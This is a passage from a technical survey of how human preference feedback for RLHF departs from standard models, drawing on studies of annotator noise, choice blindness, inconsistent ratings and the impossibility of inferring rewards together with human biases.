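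The axioms also don't guarantee that her labels will pass the cycle test, because they describe what she prefers and the test concerns how often she picks each option. The owner in the dishwasher example may satisfy all five axioms, but her labels still fail because her attention varies. So when a public dataset fails the test, as Xing found with votes on chatbots, the failure alone doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular.

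### Evaluators whose internal state changes

A person's response to a step may also depend on how earlier steps affected her mood. Suppose the owner values a shelved cup at 1 and a spill at −3, but a spill annoys her, and she gives later cups half their usual value. Two cups followed by a spill are worth 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 to her. A spill followed by two cups is worth −3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −2. Both clips contain the same steps, so without discounting, no fixed reward for each kind of step can explain the difference.

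These labels could still pass the cycle test, since each whole clip has a definite value to her. The problem is dividing that value among the steps. But if her annoyance lasts into the next pair of clips, it becomes hidden context, and her labels from different moods get pooled, just as labels from different people do. Bowling and colleagues' axioms allow the spill to have a discount of 0.5, so they cover an owner who stays annoyed for the rest of the episode, but not one who calms down after ten minutes.

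*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) adds the evaluator's internal state to the model, which the learner can observe only in part. It also lets her give feedback during an episode. If she complains just after the spill, the learner is more likely to work out why she rated the later cups low.

A simple alternative is to treat the whole history as the state, so that the reward can depend on anything that happened. But if each step can go in ten ways, a 20-step episode has 10²⁰ possible histories. Kausik and colleagues prove that when people rate behaviour, algorithms that model the internal state need less feedback than this approach. They also show that naively converting a rating algorithm to use comparisons can make the agent's total shortfall grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the agent never settles on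 good behaviour. They give another conversion that avoids this. These theoretical results rely on assumptions about how the internal state changes, and a designer would have to justify those assumptions for real people.

### When the right order is enough

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can argue that many uses don't need its probabilities to be right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes aiming for order consistency, which means that the learned scores rank pairs in the same order as the true reward. This is enough for a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because any scores in the same order give the same choice. The paper proves that a model that predicts the labels accurately enough will, with high probability, agree with the true order on at least a certain share of pairs. Developers can therefore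 use methods that improve accuracy even if those methods don't produce meaningful probabilities.

The dishwasher example partly supports this argument. A learner that chose the order with the fewest wrong predictions would rank the clips A, B, C and mispredict 31% of labels at e = 0.4, compared with 37% for the order B, A, C. The reversal came from fitting a model to probabilities it couldn't represent. But a learner that aims only for the right order can't learn the sizes of the gaps, which a robot needs for choices like the one about the tray.

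The defence also requires most labels to favour the better option. When attention is low but there is no default, a small majority of labels favour it, so enough labels will reveal the right order. A strong default can turn the majority against the better clip, and a learner that predicts the labels more accurately then reproduces the mistake more closely. In the Pell Grant example, a model that predicted every majority correctly would still leave out the information that low-income students need.

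## Which model fits the feedback people give

To test a model of how preferences produce feedback, researchers need to know the preferences already. Otherwise, they could explain almost any feedback by choosing a convenient reward function. They can get around this by giving people a reward function and seeing which formula predicts their choices, looking for patterns in the answers that no reward function could produce, changing something the model treats as irrelevant, or asking the same person the same question twice. Experiments of all four kinds now exist, though most are small.

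### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues taught people the reward function directly. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and introduced them to a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move costs 1 on a white road and 2 on brick. A coin in the cell gives 1 back, and a roadblock costs 1 more. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, and everyone drove the van through practice maps before judging anything.

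Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, either choosing the clip they preferred or answering "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers and all data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

If people judged clips only by summed reward, where a clip starts and ends would have no separate influence on their judgments. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs with the same difference in summed reward and found that people tended to prefer the clip in which the van improved its position more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test.

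As a second check, Knox and colleagues tested how well each model predicted the answers. They fitted one number per model, the scale of the rewards (which has the same role as β), on nine tenths of the data and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The last column below shows the loss converted into the probability that the model typically gave to the recorded answer.

| Model | Average loss on held-out choices | Typical probability of the recorded answer |
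|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret, the return that a clip's actions wasted, improves on the coin flip about 1.7 times as much as summed reward does. But both models are still much closer to a coin flip than to certainty. Some of the remaining loss must be noise that no model could predict, but how much can't be determined from the loss alone.

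Better prediction is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into equal portions, used the regret and summed-reward models to learn reward functions from each portion, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. With 181 or more preferences per portion, both models always scored above 0.9, and regret nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 preferences, regret passed 0.9 more often, although the difference in scores at 18 was not statistically significant. So a designer with a few hundred comparisons could have assumed summed reward with very little loss in performance.

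However, summed reward did that well only after Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, its policies were worse than random driving. They also report that summed reward fails badly in tasks of this kind unless the designer deals with the constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave undetermined.

This experiment is the best evidence for regret over summed reward, but it used only one map. Every action on that map has a certain outcome, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly. Most moves carry a small penalty, so clips of the same length often have similar returns, and summed reward then gives little basis for predicting which clip people will prefer. People may also have followed a simpler rule, such as preferring the van that got closer to its destination,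 which would often agree with regret on this map. Participants had also learned a list of prices, whereas the owner of a household robot has never assigned a value to events such as a drip.

### What people have seen the agent do

The summed reward and regret models both score a clip using only the reward function and the clip itself, so neither accounts for the agent's reputation. Under either model, showing people a film of the same agent driving badly somewhere else should not change their answers.

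Dandekar and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They randomly split 259 people into three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove more cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake.

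After attention checks, 146 people remained, and Dandekar and colleagues removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes is more likely to have the stronger preference for cautious clips, by 31 percentage points (about 66% against 34% if there are no ties).

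A model based on expected competence predicts an effect in this direction. The effect also fits the dog-training experiment of MacGlashan and colleagues, in which people's scores for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before. But neither film's viewers differed significantly from people who saw no film, so the study doesn't show whether the good driving reassured people or the crashes frightened them. Dandekar and colleagues also didn't test whether their formula predicts individual choices better than regret does.

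Seeing a crash might also make people care more about safety in general, which would change their reward function but not their beliefs about the car. Right after the films, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and a language model rated how safe the replies made the car sound. Replies from the group that saw the crashes scored lower, so the films did affect what people thought of this particular car, but they could also have made people care more about safety in general.

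If a film can change preferences, instructions probably can too, and a designer might then influence people to give feedback that fits the model. Knox and colleagues propose using the interface to nudge people towards judging by regret. Several of them pursued the idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), led by Hatgis-Kessell. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites that work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift what annotators prefer. Designers can make use of this effect, but the wording also influences labels when they give it little thought.

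### Votes on chatbots

Xing used the cycle test to look for a pattern that no set of scores can produce. He started with 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. He dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Real votes would fail the test slightly even if perfect scores existed, because a finite number of votes never matches the underlying probabilities exactly. Xing therefore needed to know how large a failure would arise from chance alone. He split the observed log-odds into the part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, and measured the remainder's share of the total squared size. He then fitted the best scores, treated them as the truth, and simulated the whole set of votes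 2,000 times.

The remainder averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result.

A single score per model is therefore only slightly inaccurate. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a perfect description of the observed win rates, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits of this loss would remain without sampling noise. For a pair that splits almost evenly, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted probability, which few developers would change their method to fix.

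The result also depends on how Xing treats ties. When he counts each tie as half a win for each side, the p-value rises to 0.06, and adding sparsely compared pairs makes the excess insignificant. He suggests that many uninformative ties obscure the pattern. The result holds when he raises the minimum to 200 votes per pair or lowers it to 50.

The votes are stronger evidence against leaderboards than against reward functions. They are inconsistent with giving each language model a single score, averaged over everything that visitors asked, but a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Suppose one chatbot is best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice. A reward function could predict every vote correctly, and the pooled win rates could still fail the test, as the pooled clicks of a consistent household did. Xing acknowledges that pooling over prompts and annotators could explain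 the result as well as limited attention could.

Xing's other dataset, from a perception experiment by other researchers, bears on the assumption of a constant β. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known. Pooled over everyone, the choices followed the logistic curve, as the noisy-choice model predicts. But the slope of the curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At the smallest gap, the first would pick the right bar about 61% of the time and the second about 94%, if neither had any other bias. Judging tilt is very different from expressing a preference, but if people differ this much on a task with a right answer, annotators seem unlikely to share one β when judging essays.

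### Choices that people fail to recognise

The tests so far assume that an answer reflects some preference, whatever formula connects the two. Wu questions this with a method from psychology for studying choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and they noticed only 13% of the swaps.

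Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response alone and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the response the person had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none.

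One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The swapped page showed an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu used language models to sort all the justifications by which response each seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Share |
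|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, but the experiment better supports a narrower claim. It shows that annotators are poor at catching mistakes in their own records, and that a written reason may have little to do with the choice it is supposed to explain. It doesn't show how often they would choose differently if they saw the same pair again. Each swap took place after the click, so an ordinary annotation system would have recorded the original choice correctly. Someone can choose for a good reason and then fail to check the next page, and more than a third of the justifications still described the response that the person had originally picked.

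In the same study, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. This result is less dramatic than the previous one but may be more worrying. In the project that created the dataset, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels record no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

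To see whether annotators do the same, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, they found 683 such pairs, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. The median annotator's rate was 56%, which implies that more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs. One person saw the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

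Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever seems important. They separated the two classes largely by content, so a changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. The sample also contained only inconsistent cases, so these proportions don't describe labels in general.

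In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report an inconsistency rate of 36%, but that figure includes four pairs of prompts that differ in meaning, for which different ratings are reasonable. For the three pairs that mean the same thing, 71% of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

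These numbers are a problem for anyone who treats a rating as an exact measurement of return, but less of a problem for anyone who uses comparisons. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 might still prefer it to an insult every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with unfamiliar questions and questions about values.

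### Experts who disagree

An obvious remedy is to hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists worked independently, using the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide that covered eight aspects of each response.

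Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects, below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable agreement. On one aspect, another measure of agreement was negative, so two ratings of the same response tended to differ more than two ratings picked at random. Disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, where the stakes are highest, and smallest for attention-deficit disorder.

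Part of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists rated consistently lower than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A learner could correct for that with separate rating bands for each person, as in the ordered logit model for stars. The rest is harder to correct. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, one gave most weight to keeping the user engaged, and one stressed the user's culture. Each could explain the resulting ratings.

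Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, and they rated single messages without the history a clinician would normally have. The study still shows that training and good instructions are not enough to produce agreement. The noisy-choice model with a single reward function would treat these experts as one careless evaluator with a low β, even though each of them may have rated carefully.

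### When noise averages out

The standard reply to all this is that individual labels don't have to be good. A developer has thousands of them, and errors cancel.

The reply is correct for errors that reverse choices at random. Suppose the robot's owner prefers a clip with a dry carpet to one with a drip 80% of the time, and a faulty button then reverses 30% of her clicks at random. The dry carpet still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the recorded comparisons. The learner can still rank the clips correctly for any rate of reversal below one half, although in this example it needs about nine times as many clicks to be equally sure of the order. But it will underestimate the strength of her preference, because the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49 and more data won't restore them. A learner that knew the rate of reversal could correct the estimate.

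Wu's experiments with reward models show the same pattern. He randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result. These artificial errors were unrelated to the choices of the 50 participants. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. The average reward gap between the better and the worse response shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For pairs that are close to even, reversing 25% of labels at random should theoretically halve the gap.

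Developers who check only accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage. When 50% of the labels are reversed, they contain no information, and the smaller model trained on them tended to give longer responses higher scores. Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained on 50% reversed labels picked no better than chance, according to a model trained on the original labels, but its own scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of options grew.

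Averaging stops working when errors depend on which pair people are comparing. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time on the pairs with the smallest gaps, where people are presumably least certain. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The test is harsher than real life, because an uncertain person picks the worse response only about half the time, and Wu reversed every label in the group. But it shows that we learn little from the percentage of wrong labels unless we also know which pairs are mislabeled.

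Errors that consistently favor one option are worse still. Suppose 30% of viewers don't look carefully and pick clip B because its kitchen is brighter, while 60% of the rest prefer clip A. A then wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the comparisons, and collecting more labels makes the learner more confident in the wrong order. Showing the clips in random positions would cancel out a habit of clicking on the left, but not this preference for brighter kitchens.

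Ghafouri and colleagues found a skew of this kind in PluriHarms. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points higher on average than the others did. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness. Careless answering could also explain it, because random answers average 50 and so pull down the average of any prompt that deserves a higher rating. People who rate everything near 100 also have less room to be inconsistent. On either explanation the average is wrong, and collecting more ratings from the same mixture of people won't correct it.

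Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. Repeating a few questions for each annotator would at least reveal who is inconsistent.

Defenders of the standard approach can also answer that richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for these patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but object that a label with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. This dispute is partly about terminology, since a model could represent the first kind of label as zero attention and the second as a default. The practical difficulty is that ordinary labels don't show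 which kind they are.

Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings would produce a stable score but hide their disagreement. If a single rater's intraclass correlation is 0.2, the average of 16 raters would have a reliability of 0.8 under the standard formula. But when one expert gives a response 5 for keeping a distressed user talking and another gives it 1 for failing to put safety first, the average would be near 3, a rating neither would defend.

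### Simulated evaluators

Much of the evidence for the models in the preceding sections comes from simulated evaluators rather than people. This is true of the tests of MAVRL, belief-aware learning and wrong beliefs about an agent, and of the comparison of regret with summed reward on 100 delivery tasks.

Simulated evaluators are free, do not tire, and have a known reward function, so researchers can measure how accurately the learner recovers it. But when the same formula generates the labels and interprets them, success shows only that the algorithm works if the formula correctly describes human feedback.

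The tests with people have other limits. MacGlashan and colleagues trained their robot themselves. Knox and colleagues had 50 participants, as did Wu, and Jafari and colleagues had three. Larger projects collect far more labels but often publish little about their quality. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most methods sections in major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between annotators.

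The experiments also can't be used to rank the models, because each one tests a different assumption on different people. None of the studies fitted summed reward, regret and expected competence to the same set of choices. The delivery game would be a reasonable setting for a first comparison, since its players already know the reward. A researcher could show half of them a van that often misses its turnings and test whether regret still predicts their choices best.

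## Whether the human model can be learned along with the reward

Every human model so far fails to fit some of the feedback people give. Instead of using a model chosen in advance, a learner could fit the human model and the reward function to the same data, and so infer whether the owner is careless, impatient or easily distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to determine both. The methods that do learn something about people's errors all add an assumption that the data can't supply.

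### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R is what she wants, and p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including her skill, biases and habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows this policy exactly, for every state.

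Suppose a cup is on the table every evening, and its owner always shelves it, though she could leave it there. Three very different pairs of human model and reward function explain this behavior.

| Planner | Reward for shelving | Reward for leaving | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | shelve the cup |
| Take the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | leave the cup |
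| Shelve the cup, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | either |

The planner in the last row would fit just as well with any other rewards. This is enough to prove the general theorem that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

Watching the owner in a second kitchen can remove some of the ambiguities in demonstrations, but not this one, because a planner can specify what she does in every kitchen. The robot can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that for any policy the robot might follow, some reward function, which her behaviour can't rule out, makes the robot's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

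### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, consisting of a human model and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Anyone with a compatible pair can compute the owner's policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
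2. Anyone with the policy can build a compatible pair with a little extra code. One such pair is a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These useless pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
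4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, also takes very little code. Simplicity therefore gives a learner no reason to prefer the intended pair to its exact opposite.

The amount of extra code depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. The argument holds only for languages that express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones do. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the intended pair.

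Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the useless ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay for wine, and why it has a larger effect for chocolate. If the conjecture is wrong, the intended pair would only be as simple as the others, so simplicity would still give the learner little reason to choose it.

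People do guess each other's wishes, though, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are roughly sensible. People could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

### The same problem with comparisons

Xing proves a parallel result for clicks, using his attention model, in which the log-odds are η + β × Δ (a default plus attention times the gap in reward). In the example of the three dishwasher clips, if attention is 1 for every pair, any rewards can fit the owner's log-odds, because each pair's default can make up the difference between the log-odds and the gap in reward.

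| Pair | Observed log-odds | Default needed if A, B, C are worth 2, 1, 0 | Default needed if they are worth 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A over C | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

Both sets of defaults reproduce her choices exactly, although A is the best clip under one and the worst under the other. In general, the default that reproduces her choices for a pair is the pair's log-odds minus β times the candidate gap. If β is zero, the owner clicks purely from habit, like the planner that shelves the cup whatever the reward.

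Suppose the learner rules out defaults but lets attention vary between pairs. The choices then determine the order of the clips' rewards, because attention can't be negative, but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit if attention is 0.4 for A and B, 2.0 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 also fit if attention stays at 2.0 for B and C but falls to about 0.004 for the other two pairs. Data could still refute this version, because no rewards would fit an owner who usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

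More clicks only make the estimate of the log-odds more precise. A Bayesian learner whose prior gave large defaults a low probability would favour some explanations over others, but more clicks would not correct a bad prior. Even the rule against negative attention is a normative assumption, because it excludes an owner who reliably picks the clip she likes less.

### Choosing from a list of biases

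Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specify a family of possible people and use Bayesian inference to choose among them. Each person has her own utilities, beliefs about the world and level of noise, and may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd.

With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one, but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100. A sophisticated planner foresees this change and avoids the temptation, while a naive planner doesn't foresee it.

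In the main example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. The model infers that her choices are either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. In another example, a person eats doughnuts on two trips out of three, and the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts.

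Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of two such walks, one that ended at the doughnut shop and one that took a detour around it. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the first walk and avoiding it for the second. So the model's inferences are much like people's, at least when people have already seen the walker choose the café twice, as these participants had. The ratings can't show that the inferences are correct, because the walker was fictional. We would expect this agreement if the model and the participants shared normative assumptions.

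The method replaces the assumption that errors are random with the assumption that its list of systematic errors is complete. If the walker errs because of forgetfulness, which is not on the list, the fitted model will represent the error as temptation, false beliefs, noise or taste.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's biases without a list of possible ones. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The learner can adjust the network to match a person's behaviour if the reward is known, or freeze the network and adjust the reward if the planner is known.

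They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because the opposite planner with the opposite rewards is equally consistent from task to task. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The learner trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards of 1,000 others.
- **People are close to optimal.** The learner first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

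Shah and colleagues used twelve simulated demonstrators in place of people, on small grids with a few rewarding or harmful squares. One demonstrator was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. They measured what share of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward function. The table averages their results over each group of six.

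| Where the learner's planner came from | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network imitating a noisy-choice planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
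| Exact algorithm for a nearly optimal planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Networks that learned the planner did better on average than those that used either fixed assumption. But the exact algorithm beat every network on all six noise-free demonstrators, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work for such demonstrators because a biased walker who still reaches the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all the agent needs to know. The exact algorithm did badly when the demonstrators were noisy, so in these grids a wrong model of noise hurt performance far more than ignoring a bias did. Shah and colleagues, who did not test real people, conclude that the network's approximation errors outweigh what it gains by learning biases, and they recommend an approach between flexible learning and assuming known biases.

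The learner without a near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards, but it best predicted what demonstrators would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the next best learner. Its wrong planner and wrong reward function together produced good predictions, as the impossibility theorem allows. A developer choosing between these learners by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked this one, even though it had learned almost nothing about the reward.

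### Measuring more than the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he looks so sure of himself. For this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. Examining her decision procedure would show whether it depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if we knew which part of the procedure represented the cards, which would be a further assumption for a human brain.

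Response times and eye movements give a cruder view of the same process. Xing analysed both in the tilted-bar experiment. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target angle, but 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

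Gaze behaved like a default. For a given gap, each extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as large as the increase from one step on the experiment's scale of gaps. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they already favour it.

A learner that infers gaps from response times assumes that people answer faster when the true gap is larger. This is plausible for two bars in plain view but doubtful for the clip in which the robot stores raw chicken above the salad. An owner who doesn't notice the chicken may take as long as she would over two equally good clips. If her speed depends on how different the clips look to her, it depends on her attention multiplied by the gap, and her choices already reveal that product. Xing recommends using response times to tell a near-tie from a hidden flaw, but his data come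 from a task that varied the gap without hiding it.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker assumption. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as one per annotator, and assumes only that within a group a faster answer means a stronger preference. It needs no formula to convert seconds into reward, and it doesn't matter if some annotators are slow at everything.

Suppose the owner prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds, and call the fitted gaps s₁ and s₂. ResponseRank maximises the probability of ranking the faster choice first:

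exp s₁ / (exp s₁ + exp s₂ + 1) × exp s₂ / (exp s₂ + 1).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last and so pushes the fitted gaps above zero. The probability is 0.49 with gaps of 2 and 1 and 0.22 with gaps of 1 and 2, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives both cases the same likelihood. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

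In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match Bradley-Terry's performance on the full data. Another method, which assumed an exact formula for response times, did worse than Bradley-Terry when the simulated annotators differed in speed.

Response times were less useful on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Ranking the pairs by the annotators' response times did poorly, possibly because the annotators also had to fill in categories and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Using the annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear added 0.6 percentage points to the Bradley-Terry score, which could easily be chance. Ranking by how many annotators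 agreed added 3.0 points and reached the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.

Inferring the strength of a preference from agreement also requires an assumption, that more people agree when the preference is stronger. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption, because the majority's preference was much weaker than the minority's. An obvious but trivial flaw can also produce more agreement than a serious one that is hard to see. The gain on RewardBench 2 doesn't show whether the assumption holds, because that benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the better response, not whether it correctly estimates how much better that response is.

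### Checking an assumption without knowing the reward

Everyone in this dispute accepts the impossibility theorem, but they disagree about how much a learner may assume. Shah and colleagues start from the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

Assuming that people are close to optimal seems reasonable for ruling out an owner who shelves cups because she hates to see them shelved, but it is harder to justify for a person who smokes every day and wishes she could stop, an example Evans and colleagues mention. A learner that assumes she is nearly optimal will conclude that she wants to smoke. A learner that allows for temptation can consider that she smokes despite wanting to stop, but both explanations predict that she will smoke tomorrow. The inferred reward depends most on the assumption when people's failings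 are systematic, and the human model was learned to account for those failings.

The learner could ask the smoker about her values. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Treating her answer as decisive is therefore another normative assumption, though in her case it seems better than assuming that she acts near-optimally.

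If a model has to treat most of a person's choices as random whichever bias on the list it assumes, the list is probably incomplete. But good predictions can't confirm an assumption, as the learner with worthless rewards showed. A stronger test requires tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows, such as the delivery game or the tilted bars. For example, a developer could learn how people judge clips in one game, then check whether the learned human model recovers the known rewards in a different game.

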